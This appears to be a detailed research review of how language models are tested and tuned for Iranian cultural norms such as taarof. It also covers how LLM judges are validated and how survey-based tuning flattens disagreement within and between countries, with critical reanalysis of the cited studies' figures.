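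Adding examples of everyday norms to the survey data raised the average to 0.89 and also improved F1. This suggests that survey answers alone are limited training data, at least for this kind of task. As with CultureLLM, though, such tests measure values only indirectly.

### What a sound survey test would need

A fair test keeps the training material separate from the survey. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on some countries and questions from the World Values Survey, then tested them on new countries, new questions and a separate Pew survey. The gains from training carried over to all three, but accuracy remained far from perfect, especially on new questions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) separates training from testing further by training on role-played conversations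 about social norms and testing on 44 survey questions.

To test a Persian model this way, researchers should ask each question in several tones and with the options in both orders, but otherwise keep the survey's wording. Nguyen and Ahmad paraphrased the question about God to avoid a refusal, and the paraphrase had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original. The results should include the number of refusals and the spread of answers as well as the average. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the whole plan in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering format afterwards.

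The tuned model should have to beat simple alternatives, such as the untuned model with "Iran" in the prompt, or a rule that always gives the most common answer. Its answers should also move toward Iran's more than toward other countries'. An adapter that made every answer more religious would bring a secular model's answers closer to Iran's, but also to Jordan's and Nigeria's.

Finally, researchers should check whether a model's survey answers predict its other behavior. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the map's questions into everyday situations and converts the model's choices back to the survey's scales, which gives a second position on the same map. If a model rates religion as very important in the survey but ignores it when helping someone plan a wedding, the two positions should be far apart.

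## How can one test whether a model follows local customs?

The most direct test is to put a model in a social situation and have people who know the custom judge its reply. This can reveal failures that a quiz would miss, because a model may define a custom correctly and still break it. The most detailed Persian test of this kind covers taarof. When tested in English, models from 2024 handled taarof no better than people with no Iranian background.

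### When "no" means "ask me again"

Under taarof, people often refuse offers they would like to accept. Suppose a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" An employee who wants some should still say no at first, and the boss should offer again rather than take the refusal literally. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe the full ritual as two refusals followed by acceptance of the third offer.

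Insistence is also easy to misread. In one scenario from the study by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, a host urges a guest who has already declined chocolate to take some, saying "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Under taarof, the guest should take the chocolate out of respect, even without intending to eat it.

However, refusing is not always polite. If an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, the executive could seem disrespectful by declining. A model therefore has to identify when taarof applies as well as perform it correctly.

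### How people and models handled taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote role-play scenarios about gifts, payment, compliments and other topics. Each scenario gives the place, the two people's roles, what one of them says and how the other should respond. GPT-4 wrote two variations of each original, and five native speakers reviewed the whole set. Of the 450 scenarios, 70 per cent call for taarof and 30 per cent do not. The paper mentions 100 originals, but with two variations each, those would make only 300 scenarios. Either way, the set has far fewer than 450 independent situations.

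Five models replied to the scenarios in English, and GPT-4 marked each reply right or wrong by comparing it with the expected response. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language), and a third were not Iranian.

| Group | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
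|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models (range) | 34–42% | 76–93% |

A model that always accepts offers and speaks directly would score well in the last column even if it had learned nothing about taarof. So the models' high scores in that column don't show that they detected when to avoid taarof.

Native speakers also departed from the expected answer in nearly one in five of the scenarios that called for taarof. The expected answers came from written descriptions of the custom, and people may follow it less strictly in practice. A model with a perfect score would therefore match the descriptions more closely than the native speakers did.

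Asking in Persian raised all five models' scores. On scenarios that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of it tuned on Persian, gained 12.8 and 11.0. The larger models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English answers showed. Naming the country had less effect. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the three larger models, though it lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5.

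Some replies followed the custom but justified it with gender stereotypes. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o's reply politely declined, as taarof requires, but called sharing food inappropriate "especially given our genders." Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply gave up a bus seat because "Ladies should be offered a seat." The expected behaviour in these scenarios is the same for men and women, and the prompts never gave the model a gender, yet the models often replied as if they were men. Non-Iranian participants gave similar reasons. A grader who checks only whether the model refused the lunch or gave up the seat would miss the stereotype.

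Gohari Sadr and colleagues also compared 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the other person's gender. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6 per cent of the scenarios with women and 30.9 per cent of those with men, and Claude showed a similar gap. Earlier research suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from distortion by the models.

These results are from 2024 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, still cites the gap of more than 40 points between models and native speakers as a finding about frontier models. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 model's score, so the test may no longer be hard for the best systems.

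### Teaching a model taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 345 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 105, keeping variations of the same scenario in the same set. They tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Judging by the percentages, 78 of the test scenarios called for taarof and 27 did not.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | All 105 |
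|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

DPO more than doubled the model's score in scenarios where taarof was expected. The score where taarof was out of place also rose, though only by two scenarios, so the model had not simply started refusing everything.

The overall score does not show whether a model performs taarof only when it is wanted. A model that performed it perfectly in every scenario, wanted or not, would score 74.3 per cent overall, close to DPO's 77.1. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for scenarios where taarof is wanted and scenarios where it is not.

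Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 57.6 per cent on scenarios where taarof was expected. Supervised fine-tuning got about one more scenario right. For a single custom that a developer can describe in advance, a good prompt may provide much of the improvement that an adapter would.

The gains from training may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the test. Its grading could also be generous. In one scenario, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn. The DPO-trained model insisted on paying and explained, "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 marked this as correct, presumably because the model insisted, although the friends were not at anyone's home.

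### Three other Persian tests

Taarof is only one part of Iranian manners. Three broader tests, PerCul, Iranian Social Norms and ELAB, measure different abilities.

*PerCul* tests whether a model can recognise something Iranian from an indirect description. In one of its 592 stories, a girl comes home and tells her mother she was first in her class. The mother fetches a small container, fragrant smoke fills the room, and the mother circles the girl while silently reciting a prayer. The correct answer is that the mother burned espand, seeds that many Iranians burn to ward off the evil eye. One wrong option is that she lit an incense stick. Native speakers supplied the topics and facts, language models drafted the stories, and people edited them.

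People answered 93 per cent correctly, compared with 81.7 per cent for the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Translating the stories into English lowered the accuracy of leading models by 6.6 to 14.5 points. In nearly half of the cases where Claude got only the Persian version right, the translation had lost information, for instance by translating the names of several kinds of sugar container as "sugar bowl". In the rest the translation was accurate, so the Persian wording seems to have helped the model retrieve the answer.

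The Iranian Social Norms dataset, by Saffari and colleagues, tests judgement of behaviour more directly. A model has to label each of its 1,699 norms as expected, normal (meaning tolerated) or taboo in a given setting. The right label can depend on the person. For example, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for men but taboo for women. When asked in English how a person from Iran would label the norms, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.61, but only 0.19 on the "normal" label. Agreement among the three annotators was also low for that label, at 38 per cent compared with 76 per cent for taboo norms, so part of the model's apparent failure may come from a vague category.

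*ELAB* (Pourbahman, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of safety, fairness and social norms. They cite taarof and *aberoo* (social dignity) as reasons Persian needs its own test, but most of the material concerns harmful or offensive content. Some of it was translated from English safety tests by GPT-4o mini, and one new set includes requests about obtaining drugs. Of the 7,271 items labelled as social norms, 6,651 belong to a set made largely of offensive texts from social media and other sources. Another model wrote 150 questions on topics such as cultural insensitivity, but a human reviewer kept only 17.

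A model can therefore do well on ELAB while knowing little about Iranian customs. Dorna2, a later version of Dorna, scored 79 on the large set of offensive texts, the second-highest of seven models. But it rejected only 30 per cent of the violations of Iranian customs in the paired scenes by Sakhaeirad and colleagues.

### Without answer options

Multiple-choice options can give away an answer that a model would not have produced on its own. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns all the PerCul stories and 535 of the Iranian norms into questions with short written answers. It asks them in Persian and scores the answers in several ways, including exact match and GPT-5's judgement of whether the meaning is right.

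| Model | PerCul, exact match | PerCul, GPT-5 judge | Social norms, exact match | Social norms, GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.9% | 74.5% | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 39.4% | 60.3% | 20.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.9% | 48.6% | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.2% | 21.6% | 11.6% | 27.3% |
| Dorna 8B | 7.3% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 15.3% |

GPT-5 may have favoured its own answers when judging, but it also led on PerCul under exact match. The social-norm scores are harder to interpret. The judge scored the three strongest models within three points of one another, all below 45 per cent. These models may have similar gaps in their knowledge, or the test may reject good answers. It accepts only one short answer to each question, though there can be several proper ways to behave in a bazaar. Iranmanesh and colleagues left out the taboos, so this version doesn't test whether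 a model recognises bad behaviour.

The researchers recommend a third score, based on the similarity between two texts' vectors, which they found agreed with people better than GPT-5 did. But on these two tests, that score is exactly five points above the judge's in nearly every row of the published tables. Independent measures would not produce this pattern, so the exact-match and judge scores are safer to use.

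### Masterpieces and tourist clichés

Branco and colleagues argue that most cultural tests use the wrong questions. They criticize, for example, BLEnD, a widely used test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries. Its makers collected questions from native speakers, then translated them and replaced the country's name. This can produce absurd questions, such as what people in China eat for Thanksgiving. Saffari and colleagues found the same question about Iran.

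Other questions, such as how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day, require generalising about a whole country. People within the country may disagree about the answer, and the answer outsiders expect is often a tourist cliché. Questions about famous artworks, novelists and historical events avoid this problem, but their answers are widely available on the web. Most large models can therefore answer them, so they barely distinguish a model tuned to a culture from one that isn't.

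Branco and colleagues propose that people raised in a culture write the test questions, without a set list of topics. Each question should have one short factual answer that anybody who grew up there would know, and ideally popular chatbots should get it wrong. The question shouldn't name the country, because people rarely do so when talking to a chatbot. For example, the guidelines rule out asking which Portuguese city is known as the "Venice of Portugal" but allow "What is the capital of stone soup?"

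The new Portuguese test separated a tuned 70-billion-parameter model from its Llama base much better than more conventional questions did. Between the 8-billion-parameter versions, however, the gaps were almost the same, at 1.5 points on the new test and 1.3 on a BLEnD-style one.

When the prompt included a one-line instruction to assume a Portuguese context, the 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 63.3 per cent and the tuned one 60.9. The smaller pair showed the same reversal. Tuning seems to have made Portugal the model's default context without adding much knowledge of it. That default is useful to people who don't want to mention their country in every question, but the instruction improved scores more than tuning did.

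The guidelines also exclude much of what we call customs. Questions with one factual answer can't test whether a model knows how to turn down an invitation, because many replies would be suitable. Branco and colleagues consider the taarof test too narrow to measure alignment with a whole culture, which is fair, but their own approach leaves out conduct altogether. Role-play scenarios test manners better than factual questions written by insiders, which are more useful for testing shared knowledge.

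### Who should grade the answers?

Native speakers are the obvious graders, but they don't always agree. The Iranian Social Norms annotators had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.56, even though all three were Muslim university students living abroad. In the taarof study, agreement among native speakers was 88 per cent. A panel with a wider range of ages, religions and regions might agree less, and a majority vote would hide its disagreements. *PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test of social bias in Persian, drew on questionnaires from 250 people of varied backgrounds.

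Language models are much cheaper judges than people. They seem to do best when they only have to compare an answer with a written norm. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of the 50 taarof replies that Gohari Sadr and colleagues checked. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged whether answers fitted a documented norm, and each agreed with the majority of three people on 18 of 20 answers. These samples are small, and the method relies on a correct description of the norm.

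Some newer judges also agree fairly well with people. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-5.2 and human annotators on 250 cultural items from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany. Training data probably includes a great deal about all five countries, so the result may not hold for Iran or for smaller cultures.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows that models' reliability as judges can vary by community. Five models and members of five African communities scored AI-generated stories for cultural fit. The correlation between the models' scores and the community's was between 0.82 and 0.89 for the Luo stories, but no model had a statistically significant correlation for the AmaXhosa stories. The models' scores for the Xichangana stories were 35 to 45 points too high. The Xichangana graders also agreed poorly with one another, at 0.33 on a measure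 where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the Hausa graders. But their average score was 24.5, so their disagreements can't explain why every model scored the stories too high.

A judge can also be much more reliable on one criterion than on another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with one human annotator on 1,238 answers about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 on one criterion but about 0.1 on two others, for which the human gave almost no points and Gemini gave about ten times as many. An average over all the criteria would have hidden this difference. With only one annotator, we can't tell whether other Igbo speakers would have been as strict.

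Percentage agreement can also mislead. In the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three Iranian annotators on 82.4 per cent of a sample of about 70 answers. The annotators agreed with one another 80 to 86 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 looks about as good as a human grader. But more than 85 per cent of the labels were "correct", so a grader that passed every answer would have agreed with the annotators at least as often. GPT-5's kappa was only 0.24. A sample needs many bad answers to show whether a judge can recognise them.

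*Jury Duty* (2026) points out that "agreement with humans" doesn't specify which humans. It recommends comparing a judge with several cultural groups and reporting the differences. For a Persian test, this could mean separate figures for older and younger Iranians, or for religious and secular ones. *CuBEs* (2026) describes a practical way to start, using at least five annotators for each of 12 cultures and measuring agreement within each culture separately.

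### A test set for several experts

A system like Matina can also fail by routing prompts badly, so its test set should include some prompts that are easy to route, some that are hard to route, and some that need no cultural expert.

| Kind of prompt | Example | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| A custom applies | A taxi driver in Tehran waves away the fare | The passenger insists on paying |
| A custom seems to apply but doesn't | A cooking teacher asks a student to taste a cake and comment on it | The student tastes it |
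| Several subjects | Plan a day in Shiraz with a colleague's parents, including sweets to bring and who pays for lunch | Good advice on the sights, the sweets and the bill |
| Iranian subject, no custom | Adjust a fesenjan recipe from four servings to ten | Correct quantities and no lecture on hospitality |
| No cultural content | Find the error in a computer program | An answer as good as the base model's |

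Graders should score each part of a mixed prompt separately. Otherwise an excellent itinerary could offset bad advice about the bill. The model is likely to produce that combination if the router picks only the tourism expert. Repeating the failed prompts with a hand-picked expert would show whether the router caused the failures.

Prompts where no custom applies show whether the model uses its cultural training where it shouldn't. A model that adds taarof (Persian ritual politeness) when asked to fix a bug would do badly on them, even if it handled every prompt about a taxi ride correctly. On these prompts, the system should do at least as well as the base model, which is the same system with its adapters switched off.

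The test should use paired scenes like those of Sakhaeirad and colleagues, one following a custom and one violating it, and give credit only when the model judges both correctly. In their study, Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 per cent of the proper behaviour but rejected only 31 per cent of the violations. Its average is 61.5 per cent, but it can't have judged more than 31 per cent of the pairs correctly.

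Each scene should also appear in Persian and English, with and without the country's name, and with the characters' genders swapped. A separate factual question about the custom would show whether a model that behaves badly lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it. People should read the reasons a model gives as well as its decision, since a refusal based on a gender stereotype can otherwise pass as good taarof.

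Each kind of prompt needs enough examples for a useful separate score. The taarof test set has 27 scenarios where taarof is out of place, so a score of 70 per cent on them has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. With 100 independent scenarios the margin would be about 9 points, and with 400 it would be between 4 and 5. Variations of the same scenario add much less precision than new scenarios.

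## Does cultural tuning teach a stereotype?

Cultural tuning can teach a stereotype. Several studies have found that models tuned on survey data give much the same answer for people who disagree. Alignment scores often don't show this, because many of them are higher when a model always gives a group's most common answer.

Suppose a survey asks how often people attend religious services, and 39, 20, 14, 10, 7, 6 and 4 per cent of people choose its seven answers. A model has to guess individual people's answers and knows nothing else about them. If it always gives the commonest answer, it will be right 39 per cent of the time. If it gives the seven answers in their true proportions, its chance of matching a given person is

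0.39² + 0.20² + 0.14² + 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.23

The model that represents the population perfectly scores 0.23 on exact match, as would a real person drawn at random from that population. The model that treats everybody as the same type of person scores 0.39.

The loss in supervised fine-tuning instead penalises a model for giving too much probability to the most common answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In this example, a model that matches the true proportions has an average loss of 1.68, while one that gives 94 per cent of its probability to the most common answer and 1 per cent to each of the others has an average loss of 2.83. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) explains that individual answers act as samples from which a model can learn how common each answer is.

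So supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a stereotype. One can still appear if training goes badly, or if developers keep whichever version has the best exact-match score. It can also come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable answer. Even a model that had learned all seven proportions perfectly would then answer as if everyone belonged to the 39 per cent.

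### Differences between groups and within them

A model that always gives a group's majority answer removes disagreement within the group, and it can either exaggerate or reduce differences between groups. If 60 per cent of people in one country agree with a statement and 40 per cent in another, the model shows everybody in the first agreeing and everybody in the second disagreeing, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the shares are 60 and 80 per cent, the model shows everybody in both countries agreeing, and the gap disappears. The loss of differences is called cultural flattening, and their exaggeration is sometimes called caricature.

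Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both. They calculated how far each simulated country's distribution of answers was from the average across countries, then divided this by the same figure for real people. A score of 100 per cent means the simulated countries are as far apart as the real ones. They simulated 300 people per country with four models, using six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a personality test in three.

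When the prompt named only the country, the scores ranged from 184 to 501 per cent, so the models exaggerated national differences. When the prompt gave a detailed profile of an invented person, the scores fell to between 14 and 59 per cent, so the models understated those differences. Yet on one common measure, the detailed profiles produced the closest match to human answers within countries in six of the eight tests, so a model can fit well on average despite a serious loss of national differences.

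Some of this flattening came from the profiles, because Chae and colleagues drew the invented people's traits from the same list for every country. The score also doesn't measure which way countries differ, so it could stay the same if a model swapped Kenya's and Germany's answers.

### Six models before and after tuning

Those models were only prompted. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), a different team from CultureManager's, studied the effects of tuning. They trained six models of 4 to 9 billion weights on survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. The training data came from 20 people per country, who each answered 31 questions. The test used the same questions but 80 other people per country, and each prompt described one person's country, age, education, social class and other attributes.

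Alignment was the average similarity between the model's answer and that person's. On questions with an ordered scale, a close answer received partial credit. Diversity was the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but lowered diversity in every model.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Majority choice rate, before → after | Answers used per question, before → after |
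|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

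The majority choice rate is the share of a model's answers that match the most common human answer. The last column, choice pool size, counts the different answers a model ever gives to a question. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian examples. Across the two versions, nine of the twelve tuned models chose the most common answer more often than people do. They conclude that tuning anchors models to the majority.

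The table supports only part of that conclusion. A model that always gave the majority answer would have a majority choice rate of 100 per cent. Tuned Gemma used 1.07 answers per question, so it gave nearly everyone the same answer, but fewer than half of its answers matched the most common human answer. The tuned models had mostly settled on a single answer to each question, and it was often not the majority answer. On a question about religious services, one version of Qwen3 favoured an answer that only 6 per cent of people chose.

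Another question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8 per cent of people chose "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models choosing a middle option that is close to most people's answers. But going by the published shares, always answering "trust somewhat" would score higher on their similarity measure (about 0.79) than the models' answer (about 0.74).

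The human diversity score of 37.9 isn't a fair target for these models because it includes disagreement within countries as well as differences between them. If every country had the proportions in the religious services example, two people from different countries would still give different answers 77 per cent of the time. The models used greedy decoding, so a model that had learned those proportions perfectly would score zero for diversity. The drop from each model's starting score is better evidence of flattening, although part of it could be correct learning if most countries share the same most common answer.

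The human score does show that a uniform model can score well on the alignment measure. Two people from different countries have an average similarity of 62.1 (100 minus 37.9). The second version of Mistral scored 69.9 for alignment while using only 1.31 answers per question, so by this measure it resembles a given person more than someone from another country does on average.

Better alignment doesn't seem to require losing diversity. The second version of Gemma gained only 2.2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. Among the tuned models, the correlation between the two scores was not statistically significant, though with so few models only a strong correlation would be.

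Alignment for the worst-matched Nigerian group fell from 51.5 to 37.6 with Qwen2.5 but rose with three of the other models. With the second versions, it fell in all six.

### Is low rank to blame?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is low-rank simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn solutions that use few independent directions. They argue that if a model has to represent 14 countries with only a few directions, the strongest patterns crowd out the weaker ones.

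Simplicity bias is different from the rank of an adapter, which the developer chooses. The bias can appear even when training can change every weight. The paper's appendix on training never mentions LoRA, so the team may have tuned all the weights. The paper's results therefore can't show that low-rank experts flatten cultures more than other methods do.

A model with a low-rank adapter can still give different answers to different groups. A rank-1 adapter computes one number from the input, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the output. If the number is +2 for religious users and −2 for secular ones, the adapter moves their answers in opposite directions. It can't also respond separately to age, because that would require a second number and a second vector.

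The evidence for the simplicity account comes from neurons, the individual numbers that a layer's feed-forward part computes on the way to its output. For each survey question, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most active neurons in every layer, then pooled the lists for all the questions. In most cases, less than 10 per cent of a model's original pool remained after tuning. The newly active neurons usually numbered less than half the original pool, and only a quarter in Qwen2.5.

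These results show that tuning changed which neurons responded most strongly and narrowed the set the models used across questions. They don't measure rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Ten neurons that vary independently give a higher rank than a thousand that always rise and fall together.

They also don't show that the narrowing caused the flattening. Training on multiple-choice questions answered with a single number might have narrowed the activity whatever the questions were about. Too high a learning rate could also have caused both the change in neurons and the repeated answers, and the appendix doesn't state the rate. A useful control would be to tune the same models on multiple-choice questions unrelated to culture and see whether the pool shrinks as much. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is not a rigorous causal test, though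 they call flattening "a physical consequence of resource allocation under rank constraints" in the appendix.

### How much disagreement survives within a country

To measure flattening within countries, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers to each question by that of the real answers from the same country. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means they are all the same. Ziaei used six questions in 12 countries to track one 70-billion-weight Llama model through general training and then survey tuning with a rank-16 adapter.

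| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| General supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| General preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Survey tuning | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss came before any survey tuning, when general supervised fine-tuning turned the pretrained model into an assistant. That stage also opened the gap between Western countries and the rest, and survey tuning widened it. By the end, the ratio was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria.

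A model that gives one best guess per person should have a ratio below 1, because people with the same profile still disagree. From the full survey data, Ziaei estimated that a perfect guesser who knew only the profiles would have a ratio of about 0.31. By this standard, the model's answers for Germany, with a ratio of 0.71, vary more than the profiles justify, while its answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya vary too little. The square of 0.31 is about 0.1, so the profiles explain only about a tenth of the variance in answers within a country, even though they describe a person's religion and general outlook.

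The most extreme case was a question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 people, while the average real answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey tuning, also answered 1 for everyone. Every country got the same answer, so this isn't a national stereotype. It probably comes from general training, which shapes how these models answer questions about violence. Few developers would want to change that in an assistant, but it makes the models a misleading guide to what Kenyans think.

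Greedy decoding doesn't explain these results, because the tuned model put almost all its probability on a single answer for each person. When Ziaei sampled answers according to those probabilities instead, only 3.7 per cent of them changed and the overall ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

The training method offers a better explanation. Ziaei used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the person's own answer as the preferred one and a different person's answer as the rejected one. If DPO training runs to its optimum, the model's odds of giving answer A rather than B become

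new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds are the number of times A beats B in the training pairs divided by the number of times B beats A, and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B, so the preference odds are 1.5, and the model starts with even odds. With β at 0.05, the value in this study, the new odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. With β at 0.1, they are about 58 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers would push the odds toward 1.5 to 1.

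A short training run will move toward the optimum without reaching it. On a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO lowered the ratio from 0.73 to 0.62, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.68. DPO's tendency to turn a narrow majority into near-certainty does little harm when teaching taarof, where one reply is usually right, but on a question such as divorce it can hide that nearly half the country disagrees.

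### When the prompt describes the user

An untuned model can also fall back on a group's typical answers when prompted. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 survey respondents and asked the models 55 values questions. The profiles listed attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent, but not country. They measured alignment as the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's.

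The team also measured how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own to the centre of that person's group. The centre is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as age group. Replacing the model with another real member of the group gives a rate of about 50 per cent.

| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, with profile | Pulled to centre, with profile | Pulled to centre, with dialogue |
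|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

To test whether the groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. In the first five models, the rate was significantly higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for all six attributes tested. These models were pulled towards the centre of the person's own group, not just towards middling answers.

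However, 50 per cent is the rate for a random member of the group. A model that knows only that someone is 57, works as a clerk and lives in Europe can do little better than give typical answers for such people, and if it did so perfectly, its rate would be close to 100 per cent. Random answers would give a low rate, which may explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B. A high rate shows that a model relies on the group, but a model can have a low rate without understanding the individual.

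The dialogue results need the same caution. Here, the model read a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments that mentioned the same attributes in passing. The rate fell for all seven models. But GPT-5 wrote the user's turns from the profile alone, so the conversations contained no real evidence of what that person believed. In the career conversations, alignment was also lower than with the profile for six of the seven models. At least some of the added variety must have been noise.

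The effect also depended on the model and on the length of the conversation. In the career test, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1 per cent after one turn, 80.5 per cent after three and 23.6 per cent with the full dialogue. Qwen2.5-72B stayed above 70 per cent throughout. With 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models gave answers further from the group's centre than they did with a profile. This test measured only the distance from the centre, not whether the answers moved closer to the users' own views.

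### Do separate experts help?

Separate experts could help keep the model's representations of different groups distinct by reducing interference between groups. CuMA, the system that routes by user profile, came closer to the human distribution of answers than single adapters did, which suggests it may preserve some differences between groups.

But a lower distance doesn't mean that the system preserves disagreement within a group. In the earlier example, 50 per cent of a group strongly agree, 30 per cent agree and 20 per cent disagree. A model that always answers "strongly agree" leaves out half the group, but it is only 0.7 steps from the group's answers. A model that gives all four possible answers equal probability is further away, at 0.8 steps.

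CuMA's answers also had lower entropy than those of single adapters, so they were more decisive for each profile. Sun and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it is one only if people who share a profile agree with one another about as much as CuMA's answers do. The paper doesn't report the entropy of human answers, so readers can't check this.

As evidence that CuMA remains diverse, the paper reports that 52 per cent of the two-word sequences in CuMA's written answers were distinct, compared with about 45 per cent for single adapters. But this measures variety of wording, and a model could express the same opinion in many ways.

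CuMA's theory assumes that differences between groups are much larger than differences within them. Ziaei estimates that a detailed profile explains about a tenth of the variance within a country, which suggests that this assumption is often false for small demographic groups. An expert for each group would still have to learn how its members disagree, and it can't learn this, even with a router, if the training examples contain only one answer per group.

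### Remedies tested so far

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the full distribution of answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) does this with LoRA, using the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence as its loss:

loss = Σ P(people) × log[P(people) / P(model)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. The loss is zero when the two distributions match and high when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 99 to 1, the loss is 1.18. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) swaps the two distributions in its formula, which gives a loss of 0.46 for the same error. Both versions are zero at a perfect match, but the first penalizes a model more for underestimating a large minority.

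*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* used the first version to train LoRA adapters on national results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average similarity to the real distributions rose from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the tuned model still scored 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general divide on such questions, and only a little came from knowledge of particular countries. The predictions also varied less between countries than the real results. Training on distributions seems to restore disagreement within countries more readily than differences between them.

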